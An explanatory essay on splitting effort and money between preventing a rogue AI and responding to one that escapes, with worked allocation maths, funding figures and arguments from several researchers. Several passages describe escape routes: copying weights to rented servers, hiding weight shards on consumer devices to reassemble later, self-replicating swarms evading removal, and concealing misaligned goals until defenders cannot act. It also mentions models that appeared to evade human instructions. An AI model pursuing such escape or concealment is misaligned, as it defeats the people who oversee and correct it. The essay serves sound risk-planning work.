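# Dividing effort between preventing rogue AI and preparing to respond to it

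## What is being divided, and why the split is disputed

AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and many researchers take seriously the possibility that a more capable system could become a rogue AI, meaning one that escapes its operators' control and acts against their wishes. Effort can go towards lowering the chance that anyone builds a dangerous system or lets one escape, or towards finding, stopping and recovering from one that has already escaped. Both draw on the same money, staff and political attention. Few people understand advanced models well enough to do either job, and a minister who spends a year on emergency shutdown powers has less time for rules on what companies may build.

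Prevention includes alignment research (work on making models do what their developers intend), testing models before release, and sandboxing, which means running an AI agent in a closed environment where it cannot, for example, post to the internet. Response means detecting, containing and removing a rogue system after it has escaped. It depends on response capacity that somebody has to pay for in advance, such as a plan that sets out who decides, legal powers to shut down a data centre, and engineers who have rehearsed cutting off part of a network. Resilience is the ability of society and its infrastructure to withstand and recover from an incident, or from the measures taken to stop it. Offline backups, spare power supplies and food reserves increase it. Economists would call prevention self-protection, because it lowers the probability of a loss, and would call most response and resilience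 self-insurance, because they reduce the size of the loss.

Prevention and response overlap more than these definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by over a hundred experts, uses "resilience" for anything that helps society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. Its "resist" category includes independent audits of AI systems before deployment, which most people would call prevention. Monitoring is even harder to classify. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from many countries, describes tools that track who is using large amounts of computing power, where and for what. A regulator could use them to enforce limits on training, and a response team could use them to find the machines running a rogue system. Spending on monitoring therefore supports both prevention and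 response, and the dispute over the split matters most for work that supports only one, such as alignment research or shutdown drills.

### What counts as loss of control

Rogue AI is one form of a wider danger, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for situations in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes that phrase alongside the broader definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The European definition covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, however hard or easy it would be to regain that ability.

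The 2026 wording is more useful for dividing a budget because it separates cases where a response could help from cases where it could not. A plan for regaining control is worth having if people can still do so, even with terrible losses, and a better plan may reduce those losses, but a plan for the aftermath is worth nothing if control is gone for good. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on this division. Extremely costly scenarios call for response plans, while impossible ones call for work done beforehand, above all hardening infrastructure so that fewer scenarios are impossible. On this view, a scenario's category depends on the defenders' preparations as well as the AI's capability.

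Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which a system works against the people trying to control it, from accidental ones, such as a chain reaction among many AI agents that runs too fast for humans to oversee. A rogue AI is an adversary that may adapt to whatever the defenders do, which makes it harder to stop than a runaway process that ends when someone breaks the connection.

Governments may not have settled on any of these definitions. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the UK's technology department how it defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. The minister's written reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes research on the problem but gives no definition. Without one, spending on the problem is difficult to count.

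### From detection to recovery

Gruetzemacher sets out the usual course of an incident in steps close to those that computer-security teams already follow.

First, a developer's monitoring system, a cloud company or a victim has to detect a problem, which is much easier inside the developer's own test environment than on the open internet. Then somebody has to verify that an AI system is causing it and that nobody controls that system, when the early signs may look like an ordinary outage or a human hacker. The harsher the countermeasure, the more certain the people ordering it need to be, and Gruetzemacher concedes that a high degree of certainty may not come quickly.

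Containment stops the system from operating freely by cutting off what it needs to run and act: data centres, networks, robots, factories and, at the extreme, electricity. The system may survive containment, so removal has to come before anyone lifts the restrictions. Otherwise the danger returns at close to its old strength. Gruetzemacher gives the example of a system that splits up its weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and hides the pieces on thousands of consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the emergency is ending, then reassembles them. Recovery, the last step, has to repair the damage done by containment as well as by the AI. Shutting down digital networks for days could by itself break supply chains.

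The response window is the time between the first usable warning and the point when a response can no longer succeed. A response works only if verification, authorisation and containment are all completed within that window. Response capacity mostly makes these steps faster. A team that already has legal powers, contacts at the cloud companies and a rehearsed plan finishes them sooner than one that has to improvise.

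### A fast scenario and a slow one

A threat model is an account of how a rogue AI would arise, act and do harm. Two invented ones show how much depends on the response window. In both, the defenders need thirty days to get from the first warning to effective containment if they are unprepared, and five days if they have a well-funded response unit.

In the fast scenario, a company is testing a model that is far better than its own security staff at breaking into computers. One night the model copies its weights to rented servers abroad. Gruetzemacher calls the period that follows the "self-exfiltration window", a brief phase in which the system is already independent but still relies on a few identifiable machines. An engineer spots the odd traffic within minutes, which is an optimistic assumption. Six hours later the system has thousands of copies, a supply of money and a foothold in the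 networks that the authorities would use to coordinate, and nobody can dislodge it any more. The money spent on cutting the response time from thirty days to five has made no difference, because even five days is too slow. Spending that money on prevention might have lowered the chance of the escape.

In the slow scenario, the escaped system can rent servers with stolen credentials and copy itself, but it plans badly and leaves traces. Its copies spread through cloud accounts and home computers as what Gruetzemacher calls an "ARA swarm" (autonomous replication and adaptation), a population of unsophisticated agents that is hard to root out because they are numerous and keep evading removal. A cloud company raises the alarm early, and defenders have three weeks before the copies become too numerous and scattered to clear. Unprepared defenders fail because on day twenty-one they are still arguing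 about who may order foreign accounts closed. Prepared defenders start removing copies on day five, sixteen days before that point. Prevention has already failed in both cases, so the whole difference in outcome comes from response spending.

On these assumptions, response capacity helps most when the window is between five and thirty days. It is useless in a shorter window, and in a longer one the defenders would have managed without it, though acting sooner would still have limited the damage.

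A system that hides for a year also counts as "fast" in this sense if it is discovered only once it has become impossible to remove, because that leaves no time for a response to work.

People who want different splits disagree mostly about which of these stories is closer to the truth. Those who expect no time for a useful response want nearly all the effort to go to prevention. Others think there would be time, or that hardening society in advance could create it, and would put response and resilience first. A third group doesn't trust anyone's forecast and would fund both. People who agree on this can still disagree about how much a response could achieve, even with weeks to spare. They can also disagree about crowding out, often called moral hazard, which is the worry that companies and governments will put less effort into prevention once response capacity exists.

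The science does not yet settle how to divide effort between prevention and response, even for people who accept that both are needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records expert disagreement on both the likelihood and the severity of loss of control, and it lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* treats incident response and resilience as necessary, "particularly when prevention is difficult", but its contributors do not all agree on how to rank its research goals.

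### Who decides, and what they spend now

Nobody decides the overall split. Governments hold the emergency powers and run the agencies that would use them. AI companies decide how to train, test and guard their own models. Philanthropic funders pay for research that governments and companies would not commission. Their incentives also differ. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers bear only part of the harm their systems might do, and the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that any single funder has an incentive to underinvest. A company can at least use alignment research in its own products, but it has much less reason to pay for a national plan to shut down data centres, including its own.

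People who work on AI emergencies often complain that nearly all the effort goes to prevention. Gruetzemacher writes that the current literature "focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention", and finds only a handful of response frameworks, most of them from 2025 and 2026, by groups such as the research organisation RAND and the AI safety group Apollo Research. This judgement is about publications, and it is harder to trace how money is divided.

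The clearest figure for prevention comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced models. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with over £15 million, and it later raised the total to £27 million. The fund has supported more than 60 projects with grants of up to £1 million each. Governments, companies and philanthropies contribute to it. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This was the only sum Narayan gave when answering the question about loss of control, but that may not mean much, since the question was about a definition, not budgets.

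The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several pledges for resilience. The same institute has offered seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects that safeguard societal systems. The £27 million for alignment is nearly seven times as much. This is about the closest like-for-like comparison the figures allow, although outside partners supplied part of the larger sum. Microsoft and OpenAI run a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which pays for work such as labelling AI-generated media and public education. By far the largest pledge is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers. Little of this funding has much to do with rogue AI. The report concludes that there is a funding gap, with known resilience spending small relative to the possible scale of the risks. For comparison, it puts private investment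 in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024.

Larger British sums followed in October 2026, but their budget headings fit the categories of this debate poorly. The government announced a package of more than £600 million for AI, including £130 million for AI cyber defence, according to Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026). The AI Security Institute receives an additional £120 million and a new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The package is also meant to spread the benefits of AI and help British AI firms grow, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), so it is not purely a safety budget. Better cyber defence would hinder human criminals as much as a rogue AI. The institute's funding is also hard to classify, because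 testing models before release is prevention, but the institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Cabinet Office warns that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding to it will take new expertise.

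None of these figures isolates the cost of containing or removing a rogue AI. They also leave out American and European public budgets, most philanthropic grants and the companies' own safety teams, so they cannot show how spending is split worldwide. They are consistent with the complaint that prevention gets most of the money aimed specifically at loss of control, but do not prove it.

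## How to calculate a split when fast and slow scenarios are both possible

To judge whether the split is a good one, a planner has to compare money spent on keeping AI systems under control with money spent on dealing with one that has escaped. Better accounts of present spending would not provide that comparison. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a simple way to make it. The paper describes three layers of defence that any threat has to get through before it can kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe. Resilience has a narrower meaning here than usual, so work done in advance to limit the spread of damage, such as hardening a power grid, counts as response.

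### The product rule

For a given risk, let c be the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let g be the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is the product of the three:

p = c × g × e

With c at 10%, g at 50% and e at 20%, their product p is 1%. One strong layer can make p tiny, so the most worrying risks are those with a realistic chance of getting through every layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this conclusion "somewhat obvious". It doesn't determine where to spend the next pound, because there may be little anyone can do about a very worrying risk.

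The effect on p depends on the relative change in a factor, so halving any one factor halves p. In the example, cutting c from 10% to 5% does as much good as cutting g from 50% to 25%, although the cut in g is five times as large in percentage points. A planner should therefore ask which factor the money can halve the most times.

A factor close to 100% is usually a bad candidate for extra effort, because getting it down to 50% means finding a defence that works half the time where nothing works now. Their example is a large asteroid. Astronomers can look for it and engineers might deflect it, which lowers c, and governments can secure food supplies, which lowers e. But an asteroid big enough to cause a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one, and people could do little between the impact and the worldwide damage. So g stays near 1 regardless of spending, and they advise against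 putting money into "futile responses".

If every layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, they would fund all of them, because returns diminish. Once a funder has paid for the cheapest improvements to one layer, the next pound does more good in another. They write that defence in depth tends to be the best policy "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". A small budget may run out while cheap improvements to one layer are still the best buy.

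Where rogue AI belongs in this scheme depends on the threat model. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They class it mainly as a "leverage" risk, which reaches global scale in very few steps and so leaves few chances to intervene. They allow that it could also be a rapidly "cascading" risk, which grows through many smaller steps, as an epidemic does. Cascading risks normally give defenders more chances to intervene, and if the growth is exponential, early action achieves far more than late action. They also point out that what counts as fast depends on how quickly defenders can act. Unlike in the asteroid case, g therefore depends partly on preparation.

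The rule leaves out interactions between the layers, which can help or hurt. This is a large gap, and the paper that proposes the rule acknowledges it. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow down research on a treatment. With AI, tools that track computing power could lower both c and g, while crowding out would mean that spending on g raises c. The rule also counts only extinction. A rogue AI that wrecked one country's hospitals and banks would leave p unchanged unless it made extinction more likely. Prevention averts that kind of disaster too, and response averts some of it, but a stocked refuge for a few hundred survivors averts none. Anyone who cares about smaller disasters should therefore put more into prevention and response than a calculation based on extinction alone would suggest.

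### A worked example with two threat models

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest extending their formula to several risks, with an explicit assumption about how each probability falls as spending rises. The same extension works for two threat models of a single risk. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A planner has a budget of 10 and spends x on prevention and y on response. Every 10 units of prevention halve the chance of an escape. Every 2 units of response halve the chance that a slow escape ends in disaster, and no amount of response helps against a fast one. Let s be the probability that an escape, if it happens, is slow. Then the remaining risk, as a share of the risk with no spending at all, is

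R = 2^(−x/10) × [(1 − s) + s × 2^(−y/2)]

The term before the bracket corresponds to c in the product rule, and the bracket corresponds to g. The example leaves e unchanged. Fast escapes contribute 1 − s to the bracket, and no amount of spending can bring it below that. If s is 0.5, response can halve the bracket at most once. If s is 0.8, response can halve it a little more than twice. If s is 0.2, even a perfect response removes only a fifth of the risk, which is about a third of a halving.

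Each halving costs five times as much through prevention as through response, but prevention works on every escape, while response works only on slow ones. Response is therefore the better use of money as long as slow scenarios make up more than one fifth of the bracket. Spending on response shrinks that share, and once it falls to one fifth, the rest of the money should go to prevention.

Calculus gives the same rule. An extra unit of x lowers the logarithm of R by (ln 2)/10. An extra unit of y lowers it by (ln 2)/2 multiplied by the slow share of the bracket. The two are equal when that share is 1/5, and solving for y gives

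y = 2 × log₂(4s / (1 − s))

Below s = 0.2 the answer is negative, which means spending nothing on response. Above roughly s = 0.89 the whole budget of 10 goes to response. In between:

- If s is 0.2, the best y is 0 and the remaining risk is 0.50.
- If s is 0.5, the best y is 4 and the remaining risk is 0.41.
- If s is 0.8, the best y is 8 and the remaining risk is 0.22.

The formula for y doesn't include the total budget. With s at 0.5, the first four units go to response and the rest to prevention, whether the total is 10 or 100. A planner with only three units would put them all into response, which illustrates the condition about "relatively much" money.

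The best use of new money also depends on what others have already funded. Suppose other funders have put six units into prevention and nothing into response, and a new funder has one unit to give. At s = 0.5, that unit initially does two and a half times as much good in response as in prevention. But if the new funder thinks s is below 0.2, the unit should still go to prevention, so a lopsided split doesn't by itself show that the neglected side should get the next pound.

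The one-fifth threshold is the number of units response needs per halving, 2, divided by the number prevention needs, 10. The split is as sensitive to these two numbers as it is to the response window. If prevention were twice as effective, halving the risk every 5 units, the threshold would rise to two fifths and the best y at s = 0.5 would fall from 4 to about 1.2. If response needed 10 units per halving, the same as prevention, it should get no effort at any value of s below 1.

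Nobody has measured how much effort a halving takes, and attempts to model it rest on strong assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and paying customers. In the main scenario, the company faces a 75% chance of catastrophe during a "takeoff period" of 18 months, in which its models go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The company can move computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start. If customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. The same loss of service lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%. In both cases, a substantial sacrifice achieves less than one halving. Gan bases the scenario on other people's judgments of risk and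 does not present it as a forecast. Loss of control is also permanent in this model, which amounts to setting s at zero, so the model does not include response.

It is easy to overestimate s, the probability that an escape is slow given that prevention has failed, because systems that beat good prevention are likely to be unusually capable. If eight of ten dangerous systems are clumsy and two are brilliant, and containment fails for one clumsy system and both brilliant ones, then four fifths of all the systems would have given defenders time, but only one of the three that escaped does. In the example, using 0.8 for s would mean giving eight units to response, while the correct value of one third would mean giving it two. Good prevention can widen this gap by stopping mainly the systems that a response could have dealt with.

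### When disagreement changes the answer

People disagree widely about s, and it is tempting to think that the disagreement is itself a reason to fund both sides. In this example it isn't. Rearranging the formula gives

R = 2^(−x/10) × [1 − s × (1 − 2^(−y/2))]

For any fixed split, R is linear in s, so the average of R over a range of possible values of s equals R at the average value. Suppose half of a minister's advisers put s at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, and the minister trusts both groups equally. The average is 0.5, so a minister who wants the lowest expected risk and cannot revise the decision later should spend 4 on response, the same as if all the advisers had agreed on 0.5.

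Diminishing returns produce the mixture. Each unit of response removes some of the slow risk and leaves less for the next unit to remove. If returns didn't diminish, the whole budget would go to whichever side reduced more risk per unit at the average s, however much the advisers disagreed. In that case, if the average were below 0.2, nothing would go to response, even if a respected minority were convinced that nearly every escape would be slow.

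Disagreement does matter to a planner who can learn something and adjust. If the minister could find out which camp was right before spending anything, the remaining risk would be 0.50 if it was one camp and 0.22 if it was the other, or 0.36 on average. Without that knowledge, the average is 0.41. Lowering it to 0.36 through spending alone would take a budget of 12 instead of 10, so in this example the knowledge is worth a fifth of the budget. Research that showed how long a response window is likely to be could therefore be a good investment, even if it neither prevented an escape nor helped to stop one.

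Learning takes time, though, and unspent money doesn't reduce risk in the meantime. In Gan's model, safety research does more good early because the knowledge it produces lowers every later risk. A planner can partly avoid this problem by first funding what both camps would pay for. In the example, the best plan includes 10 units of prevention if s is 0.2 and 2 units if s is 0.8, so the planner can buy 2 units immediately because both plans include them.

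Planners who don't want to assign probabilities to the two camps may prefer to minimise regret, the difference between the remaining risk and the lowest risk they could have reached had they known s. The table gives the remaining risk for three splits, with the regret in brackets.

| Spending on response | s is really 0.2 | s is really 0.5 | s is really 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0.09) | 0.50 (0.28) |
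| y = 4 | 0.56 (0.06) | 0.41 (0) | 0.26 (0.05) |
| y = 8 | 0.71 (0.21) | 0.46 (0.05) | 0.22 (0) |

Spending nothing on response is the best plan if s is 0.2, but it has a regret of 0.28 if s is 0.8. Spending 8 on response has a regret of 0.21 if slow scenarios turn out to be rare. With y = 4, the regret is about 0.06 at one end of this range of s and 0.05 at the other. The split with the smallest worst-case regret has y at about 3.7, close to the value that minimises expected risk when s averages 0.5.

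The two methods agree here partly because the invented range is symmetrical around 0.5. Awkwardly, when a planner minimises the worst regret, the most extreme views they take seriously determine the answer, however few people hold them. If the planner also accepts that every escape might be fast, so that s might be 0, the best y drops from about 3.7 to 2.6 and the worst regret nearly doubles, to about 0.10. A single adviser could cause this change, whereas with expected risk, one adviser among fifty would barely move the average.

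Gan applies the same regret test to fixed rules for dividing computing power. Committing to a rule before anyone knows how well safety research works causes little regret in the cases tested, except where safety research also makes models more capable. A roughly similar exception applies to prevention and response, where a mixed split is a low-regret compromise only if money spent on one side doesn't change how effective the other side is. Planners may have another reason to mix if they are ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike not knowing the probabilities at all, or if they think of response as self-insurance.

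### What would have to be true for a measure to pay

A planner who doesn't trust any estimate of s can use break-even analysis. The planner starts with the cost of a measure and works out how likely the danger would have to be, and how well the measure would have to work, for the benefits to cover that cost. The planner then only has to judge whether the real figures are likely to be above or below the threshold, which is often easier than estimating them precisely.

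Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied this reasoning to AI disasters in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, published by RAND in October 2025. RAND describes the report as a cost-benefit logic for "what must be true" if prevention, mitigation and response are to justify their costs. Jackson and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible cases that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Most of these cases are far less severe than a world-ending catastrophe.

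The same method can be applied to a response unit, again with invented figures. The unit costs $1 billion over ten years. A slow escape would do $1 trillion of damage without it, and the unit would reduce that by a fifth, or $200 billion. It therefore pays for itself if the chance of a slow escape in those ten years is at least 0.5%. For someone who thinks half of all escapes would be slow, that means at least a 1% chance of any escape, and for someone who puts s at 0.2, at least 2.5%. Two people who disagree about s can still agree to fund the unit if each thinks the chance of an escape is above their own threshold.

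Break-even analysis is not much use for extinction because the thresholds are so low. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, which makes the lives of the roughly 340 million people in the United States worth about $3.4 quadrillion. A $10 billion research programme would therefore break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by three in a million. Almost any serious proposal could claim to do that, and no experiment could disprove the claim. The method is more informative for medium-sized incidents, where some measures would clearly fail to break even.

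Those incidents may also be common. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents are probably inevitable once companies connect AI agents to complicated systems that already fail in unforeseen ways. The largest incidents in the 2025 report would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out much of the economic benefit of AI. If Jackson is right, some response capacity could justify its cost through ordinary accidents alone, and any protection against a rogue system would be a bonus. For example, a team that can trace a malfunctioning agent through a cloud provider's network would be useful every year, though a plan for cutting a country off from the internet would be much harder to justify this way.

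A similar test can apply to prevention. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed 23 policies to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research, including sharing information about how far companies have automated their research and protecting whistleblowers. Its criteria include that a policy should "have upside" even if such automation and its risks prove unlikely, and that it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Screening proposals this way limits regret if the danger turns out to be small. It also tends to exclude measures that would be worth taking only if the danger is real, such as a long halt to training, and those may matter most in a fast scenario.

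Break-even analysis is better suited to deciding whether to increase a budget than to deciding how to split it. If a response unit returns twice its cost and an alignment programme returns twenty times its cost, both pass the test, so passing does not settle the split. A planner with a fixed budget should still begin with the alignment programme.

### How large the whole budget should be

The case for spreading money depends on how much of it there is. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what a society should spend. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and that it carries a single risk of killing everyone, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. People can reduce the risk by consuming less during that period.

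Jones begins with a rough calculation of the best level of spending on safety. At that level, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. He uses 0.01 for the first and 1% for the second. The third is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000. The product is 1.8%, so spending should be at least about 1.8% of GDP.

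Jones's full model produces much larger figures. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and he gives no weight to future generations. With an initial risk of 1%, the best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also value a future population only as large as the present one. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best level never falls below 5%.

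The jump from 1.8% to 15.8% comes mainly from the assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk. By Jones's formula, spending 15.8% of GDP for a decade would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. At that point, a 1% rise in spending would reduce the risk by about 0.27%, about 27 times the effect in his rough calculation. Nobody has evidence for either number, and Jones treats his parameters as highly uncertain. He ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including initial risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

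In some runs, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. This happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. With an initial risk of 0.1%, it would be 0.3, so the best level of spending would be zero. Someone who thinks the risk is very small, or that money can do almost nothing about it, can therefore accept the whole model and still oppose any spending.

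Jones also compares the risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that there is little sense that this was the right amount. His comparison treats lost output as a form of spending, so the cost of deliberately slowing AI development would count towards his total, as would research grants. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact figure but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, thousands of times the £27 million that the Alignment Project has raised in total.

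Another economic model supports the same conclusion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a benevolent planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to completely eliminate a risk of even around 1%, which is at the very bottom of the range of expert estimates. Their figure measures how much complete safety is worth, so it is a poor guide to how much a real programme should cost, since no available programme can remove all of the risk.

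Neither model divides the money between prevention and response. Jones's formula doesn't distinguish a dollar spent on alignment from a dollar spent on shutdown drills. But if the right total is anywhere near 1% of GDP, it would be large enough to exhaust the cheap improvements in any one layer, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument for funding all of them would apply. A shortage of skilled people might bring on diminishing returns well before that, because a laboratory can't hire a thousand more alignment researchers if there aren't that many, while a government could use the same money to buy backup power supplies. A foundation with $5 million is too small to exhaust the cheap improvements in any layer. It can leave it to the field as a whole to fund every layer, and put its entire grant into the one where the next dollar removes the most risk, given its view of s and what others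 already fund.

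## The case for putting nearly everything into prevention

A planner who puts s close to zero gives prevention the whole budget. The best-known defenders of roughly that position are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They want governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, and make their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is about systems of that strength, and it is much weaker when applied to the clumsy self-copying agents of the slow scenario.

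### Why a response would come too late

The argument starts with the claim that a capable system whose goals conflict with its developers' wishes has a reason to hide this and behave well while they can still stop it. If it acts too early, they retrain it or switch it off. So the better it plans, the less likely defenders are to get a warning they can use.

Even if the defenders do get one, they then need telephones, computer networks, cloud companies' control systems, electricity and people who follow orders. An AI that is better than any human at breaking into computers, and at persuading or paying people, could reach most of these first.

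Developers also won't get a second attempt. They can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair in flight.

If all of this is right, response is futile and all effort should go to prevention. But some parts of the argument are stronger than others. Irreversibility alone is no reason to neglect response, since a timely response is more valuable when nobody can undo the disaster, provided there is time for one. The system's reach depends partly on preparation. A government can buy radios that work without the internet and hand-operated circuit breakers, although a system that could fool or bribe the person at the breaker would still be a problem. The system's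 ability to hide matters most, because without a warning nobody would know to use this equipment.

With the worked example's invented costs, a planner who is only 80% sure that an escape would leave no time to respond still spends nothing on response.

Hiding would have to work every time, though, even for earlier systems that are capable enough to misbehave but too clumsy to conceal it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pressure to slow AI down has grown in recent months, partly because of models that appeared to evade human instructions. People noticed those models, but Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the systems people catch are the ones bad at hiding. That is true, but it also means that a weaker system might give the world a warning before a stronger one exists.

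### A ban, or brakes

People who want to put nearly everything into prevention disagree about which kind of prevention to pursue. MIRI mainly wants to halt AI progress. According to a 2024 blog post that Joe Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people are not yet clever enough to solve alignment and shouldn't try. They would use the time gained from a halt to make some humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to those humans. MIRI has also proposed an international agreement, known as Plan S, that would include both the United States and China and stop further progress.

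Other campaigners object to any plan that merely slows development. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour doesn't remove the danger, and writes, "You need to stop the car!"

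In the United States this position has reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Campaigning for such a law costs little compared with a research programme, and it competes with response work mainly for legislators' time.

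Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes a more moderate case in a 2026 essay. He wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes" so that they can restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. He argues that opponents who admit that some realistic futures require restraint are in effect planning to die in those futures.

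Carlsmith also asks when delay would stop being worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the catastrophe risk or the deaths. He thinks that is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. By the same reasoning, he rejects requiring something like a formal proof of safety before anyone restarts development, because the other risks keep adding up in the meantime.

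The ability to slow down AI development is of little use if each country expects the others to race. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country's best choice depends on what its rival does. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have a strong reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides racing and both sides waiting are stable outcomes. Many people instead compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a country that visibly prepares to slow down makes it safer for the other to do the same. The example assumes that both governments believe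 in the danger, since a government that doesn't will race anyway.

Carlsmith has serious doubts about the international restraint he proposes, which could concentrate power in one project or country and let authoritarian states catch up. He still supports a large effort on restraint, but he thinks abandoning alignment research for it would be a mistake, because there are plausible futures, with and without a slowdown, in which that research determines the outcome.

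### What slowing down might achieve

The economist Li Gan has tried to estimate how much extra safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his model of a single company, which left out competition, it cut the chance from 75% to 51%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three rival companies in the same takeoff period.

The danger in any month has two sources. One is having a model of a given capability in use, and the other is training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both:

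monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. At a given level of capability, h is the danger of using a model and k is the danger of moving beyond that level. S is the stock of safety knowledge. It grows by 0.086 a month at the usual level of safety research, so the danger at a given capability and speed halves about every eight months. H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A slower company spends more months exposed to the danger of the models it already has, but it reaches each new level with more safety knowledge.

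| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, with 25% as a lower case | Same for the 75%; Gan chose the lower case |
| Chance of catastrophe if the government caps each company's risk | 40% | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
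| Computing power for capability research and for safety | 50% and 5% | Assumption |
| Hazard in the second half of the capability scale | Three quarters of the total | Assumption |
| Productivity of safety research | Halves the danger every 8 months | Gan fitted it to the 40% |
| How strongly the prize rewards speed | | Gan fitted it so that racing companies choose the 50% |

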